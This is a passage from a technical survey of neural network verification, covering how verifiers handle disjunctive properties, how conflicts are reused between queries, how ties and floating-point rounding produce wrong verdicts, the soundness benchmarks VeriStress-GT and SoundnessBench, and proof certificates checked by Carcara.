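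CORA also uses the factors to choose inputs to test. For each inequality of the unsafe set, it chooses the factors that push the output furthest towards satisfying it and runs the network on the corresponding input. For B in the running example, this input is x = 1, which is a violation. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this search found 647 violations within 50 iterations, compared with 257 for a standard attack that takes one step along the gradient.

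The table compares CORA without and with the refinement. The averages include only problems that both versions solved.

| Benchmark | Solved | Average subproblems | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 99.5% and 99.5% | 1,611.2 and 651.5 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| safenlp (sentences) | 80.8% and 89.2% | 4,401.8 and 1,529.2 | 1.6 and 0.3 |
| cora (images) | 40.0% and 81.1% | 3.5 and 1 | 4.9 and 0.1 |
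| tllverifybench | 100% and 100% | 117.6 and 110.8 | 18.7 and 36.1 |

The refinement helped most on networks with many inputs. The networks in acasxu have five inputs and those in tllverifybench have two, so splitting the input region alone already works well on them. On ACAS Xu, the average time did not improve, but the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. On the image benchmark, the number of violations found rose from 54 to 128, while the number of proofs stayed at 18.

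### Why an "or" weakens the pruning

Assuming that a violation exists is most useful when all violations lie close together, but an "or" can put them in different parts of the region. With ε = 1.5, B reaches A on [0.75, 1.5] and C reaches A on [−1.5, −1.25]. These intervals make up one third of the region, but the smallest interval containing both is the whole region, [−1.5, 1.5]. Assuming "B or C wins" therefore removes nothing, while assuming each win separately removes 75% of the region for B and 92% for C.

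INVPROP and CORA need linear inequalities that every unsafe output satisfies. When the unsafe outputs are those with "B ≥ A or C ≥ A", no useful inequality of this kind exists unless other bounds limit the scores, because every safe point lies halfway between a point where B ≥ A and a point where C ≥ A.

Kotha and colleagues recommend INVPROP for the object detector because a violation there must satisfy all the output constraints at once. They also tested a case where satisfying either of two constraints is enough. They trained a small network with two ordinary classes and a third output for unfamiliar inputs, and looked for all inputs where either ordinary class scores at least as high as the third output. INVPROP's single convex estimate was 4.39 times as large as the true set. An exact mixed-integer method took 26 minutes and reduced this ratio only to 1.47, because the true set is not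 convex. Splitting the input region into four quadrants reduced INVPROP's ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds. Splitting the inputs can therefore replace splitting by class if it separates the different kinds of violation.

Koller and colleagues define their refinement for a single polytope and do not discuss unions. A verifier therefore has to split robustness with more than two classes into targeted queries before it can apply the refinement.

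Zhou and colleagues collect the linear bounds for several requirements and apply them jointly. Negating requirements joined by "and" gives violations joined by "or", so a bound on one margin can validly remove inputs only from the search for that margin's violation. If a verifier applied both restrictions to one region at ε = 1.5, it would keep only inputs with x ≥ 0.75 and x ≤ −1.25. No input satisfies both, so the verifier would report a false proof. Zhou and colleagues do not explain in the main text how their tool keeps the alternatives separate.

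This also limits how much work the alternatives can share. The bound h1 ≥ 0.75 holds wherever B wins, but it is false at x = −1.3, where C wins. Bounds that assume B wins can therefore be used only in the query for B, while ordinary bounds on hidden neurons hold for every input and can be shared across all classes. So it makes sense to bound all margins together first, then prune separately only for the classes that remain.

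### Reusing conflicts from an earlier query

A solver that runs several queries can still reuse some results from earlier ones. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this with conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur in any violation. In the query for B, for example, "h1 is inactive" is a conflict by itself, because the margin over B is then 1.5.

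The rule for reuse depends on a relation called refinement. Query 2 refines query 1 if both use the same network, every input allowed in query 2 is also allowed in query 1, and every output that counts as a violation in query 2 also counts as one in query 1. Any violation found in query 2 is then also a violation in query 1, so a combination of ReLU states that is impossible in query 1 is also impossible in query 2.

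Applied to robustness over a fixed region, the definition has these consequences:

- Conflicts from the untargeted query are valid for every targeted query, because "B ≥ A" is one way of satisfying "B ≥ A or C ≥ A".
- Conflicts from a simple targeted query are valid for the strict query with the same target, which only adds inequalities.
- Conflicts from one targeted query are not generally valid for another target, or for the untargeted query.

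Ignoring the last point can produce a false proof. With ε = 1.5, the query for B yields the conflict "h1 is inactive", but C wins at x = −1.3, where h1 is inactive. If the query for C reused that conflict, the solver would skip this violation and answer UNSAT.

Conflicts for different targets can still be combined. "h1 is inactive" rules out a win for B, and "h2 is inactive" rules out a win for C. If both hold, neither class can win, so the pair is a valid conflict for the untargeted query.

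Under the definition, a solver could try the untargeted query first and, if it times out, pass the conflicts it found to the targeted queries. Elsaleh and colleagues did not test this. In all three of their tasks, the output condition stays the same and only the input region changes.

The method is implemented in Marabou and uses CaDiCaL, a solver for true/false formulas, to manage the conflicts. At each step of the search, CaDiCaL receives the ReLU states fixed so far. If they contain a known conflict, Marabou abandons that branch. If they contain all but one part of a conflict, the remaining ReLU must take the state opposite to the one in the conflict, so Marabou doesn't need to split on it. Marabou also keeps the encoded network between queries and can add or remove constraints around it, which would suit a series of targeted queries.

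The first task was to find, to within 0.001, how large a change an MNIST network tolerates around each of 1,000 images. A binary search tests different sizes of change, and each query inherits conflicts only from queries that cover larger regions. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

The second task used 491 queries from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever a query timed out, the program halved its region and passed the conflicts to both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92x speedup. Inherited conflicts ended a branch or fixed a ReLU state an average of only 1.7 times per task. They may still have saved this much time because a single cut near the top of a search tree can remove many cases below it.

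The third task was to find a small set of pixels sufficient to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. For those images, reusing conflicts reduced the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. During roughly the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, because recording conflicts takes time.

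Elsaleh and colleagues record all the ReLU choices on a failed branch, including any that did not contribute to the contradiction. Shorter conflicts would apply to more branches, but finding them requires additional analysis.

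## Wrong verdicts caused by ties, rounding and mishandled alternatives

A verifier can return a wrong verdict even when the property is negated correctly. Some solvers do not accept the exact inequality that the negation requires. Others model the network with real numbers, although the deployed network rounds, and at least one tool combined its answers incorrectly. Researchers documented most of the known cases between 2021 and 2026.

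### When two classes tie

In the running example with ε = 0.75, A and B both score 1.75 at x = 0.75, and A scores higher everywhere else in the region. The exact negation of A > B is B ≥ A, which the tie satisfies, so the query is SAT. The strict query, B > A, is UNSAT because B scores higher than A only when x > 0.75.

Whether this network is robust depends on the paper's definition. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts a margin of zero as a violation, so the network is not robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that no other class score higher, which makes the same network robust.

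A deployed classifier must output one label even when two scores are equal. Software typically picks the tied class listed first in the outputs. If the order is A, B, C, the network predicts A at x = 0.75, but if the order is B, A, C, it predicts B. The exact negation of "the deployed label is A" is therefore that some class listed before A has a score ≥ A's, or some class listed after A has a score > A's.

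The next table covers inputs from −0.75 to 0.75. It omits C, which cannot reach A's score there.

| Property | True? | Exact negation | Exact query | Query with ≥ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B | no | B ≥ A | SAT | SAT |
| A ≥ B | yes | B > A | UNSAT | SAT |
| Deployed label is A, A listed first | yes | B > A | UNSAT | SAT |
| Deployed label is A, B listed first | no | B ≥ A | SAT | SAT |

The cases in the second and third rows are false alarms. The negation of an "at least" property is a strict inequality, so a solver that accepts only ≥ and ≤, such as Reluplex, counts ties as violations. If the solver returns SAT, the user can evaluate the property at the returned input and discover the tie, but the property remains unproved because a real violation may exist elsewhere in the region.

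Using > where the negation needs ≥ is more dangerous because it can produce a false proof. At ε = 0.75, MIPVerify's strict condition makes the query UNSAT even though A and B can tie. The proof is false if the property is A > B, or if the software lists B first and therefore picks B in a tie.

One way to express a strict inequality with ≥ is to require a small lead, such as B ≥ A + 0.001. This removes the false alarm at ε = 0.75. But at ε = 0.7503, B can win by up to 0.0006, and the query misses it.

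DNNV uses the smallest lead the computer can represent. To rewrite S < −5, it replaces −5 with the next lower representable number, about −5.00000048 in 32-bit arithmetic, and changes < to ≤. No 32-bit number lies between the two constants, so the old and new conditions accept the same 32-bit outputs.

The rewriting is exact only if the solver uses the same numbers as the executed network. If the steering angle would be −5.0000003 in exact arithmetic, the network may round it to −5.00000048, which violates the property, but a solver that uses real numbers would not count −5.0000003 as a violation of the rewritten condition. A solver that tolerates errors of one millionth cannot distinguish −5 from −5.00000048.

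### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Near 0.75, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000006 apart.

This is enough to change verdicts in the running example. If the region ends at 0.74999999, A is ahead of B everywhere in exact arithmetic, so a verifier can prove A > B. But a program that converts the input 0.74999999 to 32 bits stores 0.75, computes a tie and predicts B if B comes first in the list. Conversely, at 0.75000001, B wins in exact arithmetic, but the program again stores 0.75 and predicts A if A comes first.

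Szász and colleagues point out that rounding can turn a negative margin into zero. Under their definition a zero margin is safe, so the deployed network and the real-valued network can have different sets of safe inputs.

The order of additions also affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 because 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Every neuron adds up many terms, and their order depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs in a batch.

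Careful verifiers round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. But Szász and colleagues prove that if the deployed network may add terms in any order, then for some inputs and some order of calculation it computes a value outside that interval.

They then built networks to exploit this gap, starting from an MNIST network trained for robustness and inserting neurons whose sums depend on the precision or order of addition. For certain values of these sums, the network switches to wrong labels, and its accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

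Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. The right response was to certify no image as robust.

| What triggers the wrong labels | Configurations that responded correctly |
|---|---|
| A different precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 10 |

The hardest trigger never activated in the eight deployment settings tested, although some possible order of addition would activate it. All of these networks were deliberately built to mislead verifiers, so the results show that a proof can fail after deployment, but not how often this happens to ordinary networks. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round. Bounds that follow the deployment's order of addition, precision and rounding rules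 would be sound, but only if those are known and never vary.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated small competition networks into C programs and reran the violations that verifiers had reported for 208 properties. At least one violation survived for all but two of the properties. This covers only violations that disappear. Manino and colleagues had to trust the original verdicts for properties that a verifier had proved.

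A property can hold for real numbers and fail in 32-bit arithmetic. Over the real numbers, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But a C implementation returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger x = 15.00000286.

Programs that verify C code can take rounding into account, so Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems with known answers. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved the most, 371, but also reported 121 violations that do not exist. PeSCo gave ten false proofs. Of the 331 problems taken from the neural network competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Checking the code directly is not yet a practical replacement for verifying the real-valued network.

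Under the 2026 competition rules, two opposite answers to a borderline query can both earn full points. In the running example with ε = 0.74996, A exceeds B for every allowed input, so the correct answer is UNSAT. But a tool that reports x = 0.74996 as a violation also earns full points, because it misses the constraint B ≥ A by only 0.00008, which is within the tolerance for outputs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed version of ONNX Runtime they use to check violations also rounds, so its verdict on a borderline input is reproducible but might differ in another implementation.

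### Test problems that are robust by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) introduced VeriStress-GT in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. It generates networks and regions built so that the answer is known in advance. They used it to create 225 robustness problems, for all of which the correct answer is UNSAT.

| Construction | Why no violation exists | Problems |
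|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | the region stops just short of the nearest violation | 31 |
| Exclusive pairs | two ReLUs in a pair can never both be zero | 14 |
| Input corners | every wrong score is highest at a corner of the region, and the generator evaluates all corners | 22 |
| Constant region | the first layers map the whole region to a single point | 5 |
| Contracting layers | each layer shrinks the differences between inputs | 50 |
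| Paired biases | the correct score is a positive constant plus terms that cannot be negative | 46 |
| Attention (two designs) | formulas limit how far the scores can move | 35 |
| Polynomial | a numerical search finds no tie in the region | 22 |

For the exact-radius problems, an optimisation program computes the distance to the nearest input at which some wrong class's score equals the correct class's, as MIPVerify can. The generator then multiplies this distance by a factor such as 0.999 to get ε. In the running example, the radius is 0.75, so ε is 0.74925 and the smallest margin is only 0.0015.

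The exclusive pairs exploit a weakness of methods that bound each neuron separately. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs receive x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1. These inputs add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. But each input can be negative on its own, so a method that treats the ReLUs separately must allow for both outputting zero. The network takes the larger output from each of many such pairs and uses the smallest of these as the correct class's score. Every other class's score is zero. Adding pairs makes the problem harder without changing the answer.

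The labels for the polynomial networks are not analytically proved, although Troxell and colleagues describe all the labels that way. For these networks, the generator minimises the squared margin from 50 random starting points and keeps the problem if the result is at least one millionth. Finding no tie in 50 attempts is good evidence that none exists, but it is not a proof. The exact-radius labels are only as accurate as the optimisation program that computes the radius.

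They ran five verifiers with a limit of ten minutes per problem:

| Verifier | UNSAT (correct) | SAT (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false SAT answers to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers reported violations when the region's radius was 0.999 times the exact radius. Similarly, in the running example, a solver that accepted errors of up to 0.002 in B ≥ A would report x = 0.74925 as a violation, even though A exceeds B by 0.0015. Actual tolerances are usually much smaller, but errors can add up over many layers.

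All five verifiers proved every problem with contracting layers, but their results differed on the 14 problems with exclusive pairs. PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

To explain timeouts, Troxell and colleagues compute five measures for each problem:

- the smallest margin found by sampling
- the looseness of interval bounds
- the share of undecided neurons
- the variety of slopes within the region
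- the number of input directions that affect the margin

In an older MNIST benchmark, the interval bounds for the last 16 problems were several orders of magnitude looser than those for the others, which suggests that tighter bounds would help more on those 16 than better splitting.

### A verifier that kept only the last answer

If every test problem is robust, the tests can reveal false SAT answers but not false UNSAT answers. Troxell and colleagues therefore also made problems with regions slightly larger than the exact radius, so that a violation had to exist. A popular open-source verifier, which the paper does not name, returned UNSAT for some satisfiable queries.

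The fault was in an optional step that runs before the main search and uses mixed-integer programming. It checked the alternatives in the output condition one after another but returned only the result of the last one. With ε = 1 in the running example, and B checked before C, the step would go as follows:

1. It checks B ≥ A and finds a violation such as x = 0.8, so this alternative is SAT.
2. It checks C ≥ A. The margin over C is at least 0.25, so this alternative is UNSAT.
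3. It returns UNSAT, and the user receives a proof that the network is robust.

If the step checked C first, it would return SAT, which is correct.

| ε | Query for B | Query for C | Correct verdict | Faulty, B then C | Faulty, C then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| 1 | SAT | UNSAT | SAT | UNSAT | SAT |
| 1.5 | SAT | SAT | SAT | SAT | SAT |

The false proof occurs only when the optional step is switched on, an alternative before the last one contains a violation, and the last one contains none. The step could also report a proof when an earlier alternative had timed out.

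The developers accepted a fix that applies the usual rule for combining verdicts.

### Violations planted during training

Many verifiers run a quick attack before the slower search for a proof. If the attack finds a violation, the verifier stops, so any bug in the proof search stays hidden. SoundnessBench avoids this by including violations that attacks cannot find.

Zhou and colleagues chose ten random inputs for each of 26 small networks and, near each input, a point that they wanted the network to mislabel. The training loss had two conflicting parts. One pushed the wrong class ahead at the chosen point but did not reward leads above 0.01, because larger leads made the violation easier to find. The other trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else, using attack results from up to 300 recent rounds.

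Zhou and colleagues then attacked each network with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. They kept the 206 planted violations that survived. They also included inputs without planted violations, so that developers could not assume every answer should be SAT.

An UNSAT answer to a query with a planted violation is certainly wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have two figures, one for splitting on neurons and one for splitting on inputs.

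| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 and 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 and 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh activation and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it did not, so the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it interacts with the solver Gurobi.

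Two verifiers made the same mistake here because they shared code. When the correct answer is unknown, the competition compares verifiers with each other, which would have counted their agreement as support for a false result.

The verifiers' own searches also missed most planted violations, so the verifiers often timed out. A timeout does not show that a verifier's proofs are sound, so the absence of wrong verdicts on SoundnessBench is limited evidence of soundness. All SoundnessBench classifiers also have only two classes, so there is one wrong class and the negation of robustness has no "or". The benchmark therefore could not have revealed the bug that kept only the last answer. To reveal it, a test needs at least three classes and a violation that only some of the wrong classes can produce.

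The α,β-CROWN team submitted a version of SoundnessBench to the 2025 competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every query in this version is satisfiable.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Test problems can reveal that a verifier has bugs, but they cannot confirm its answer to a new query. A proof certificate can. For a query with an "or", the certificate has to rule out every alternative and also establish that no alternative is missing. With ε = 0.6, a proof for the running example has four steps:

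1. The query requires B ≥ A or C ≥ A.
2. B ≥ A is impossible, because the margin over B is at least 0.3.
3. C ≥ A is impossible, because the margin over C is at least 0.65.
4. Step 2 removes the first alternative in step 1, and step 3 removes the second. Nothing is left, so the query is UNSAT.

Such a proof would have exposed the bug that kept only the last answer. With ε = 1, the verifier could justify step 3 but not step 2. A checker would find that the case B ≥ A was still open and reject the proof.

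*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in Alethe, a standard SMT proof format that several independent checkers can read. Picid combines Marabou, which handles the linear constraints, with CaDiCaL, which chooses the ReLU states. As in the certificates of *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, each case ends in a contradiction and the cases must cover all possibilities. The proofs also justify each bound that Picid derives from a ReLU. When Picid divides a query among several processors, it adds final steps that combine their proofs into one.

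Picid does not yet accept an "or" in the output condition, so for MNIST networks with ten classes, Isac and colleagues split each robustness property into nine queries, turning 60 properties into 540 queries. Each UNSAT answer can have its own proof, but those proofs do not show that the nine queries together cover the original property. The checker would therefore not detect a splitting error, such as a missing class. The published results count individual queries, so they do not show how many of the 60 properties had all nine parts proved.

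Carcara, a checker that uses exact arithmetic, examined Picid's proofs on four benchmarks. The table gives the results without parallel processing. A proof with gaps contains steps that Picid could not justify and marked as missing.

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proofs | Proofs with gaps | Invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| Controllers (cersyve) | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
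| Sentences (safenlp) | 249 | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | 212 | 204 | 0 | 0 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of the proofs were valid, but these counts give 510 out of 514, or 99.2%. The checker returned no result for the other 54 UNSAT answers. Picid settled some of them in preprocessing, which produces no proof, and some checks ran out of time or memory.

On one controller query, Picid returned UNSAT and Marabou returned SAT. Picid was wrong, and its proof had gaps in the cases where the error could have occurred. Without the proof, a user would have known only that the two verifiers disagreed.

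Checking a proof can take longer than solving the query. On the sentence benchmark, Picid took an average of 19 seconds to solve an UNSAT query and Carcara took 50 seconds to check the proof. NeuralSAT also produces proofs, but its checker must re-solve many optimisation problems, so a user must trust another large solver. Carcara has no formal proof of correctness. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for neural network proofs, a 2025 program written in the Imandra system, and it does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers rely on.

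Even a fully checked proof is about real numbers, so it does not cover the rounding in a deployed network.
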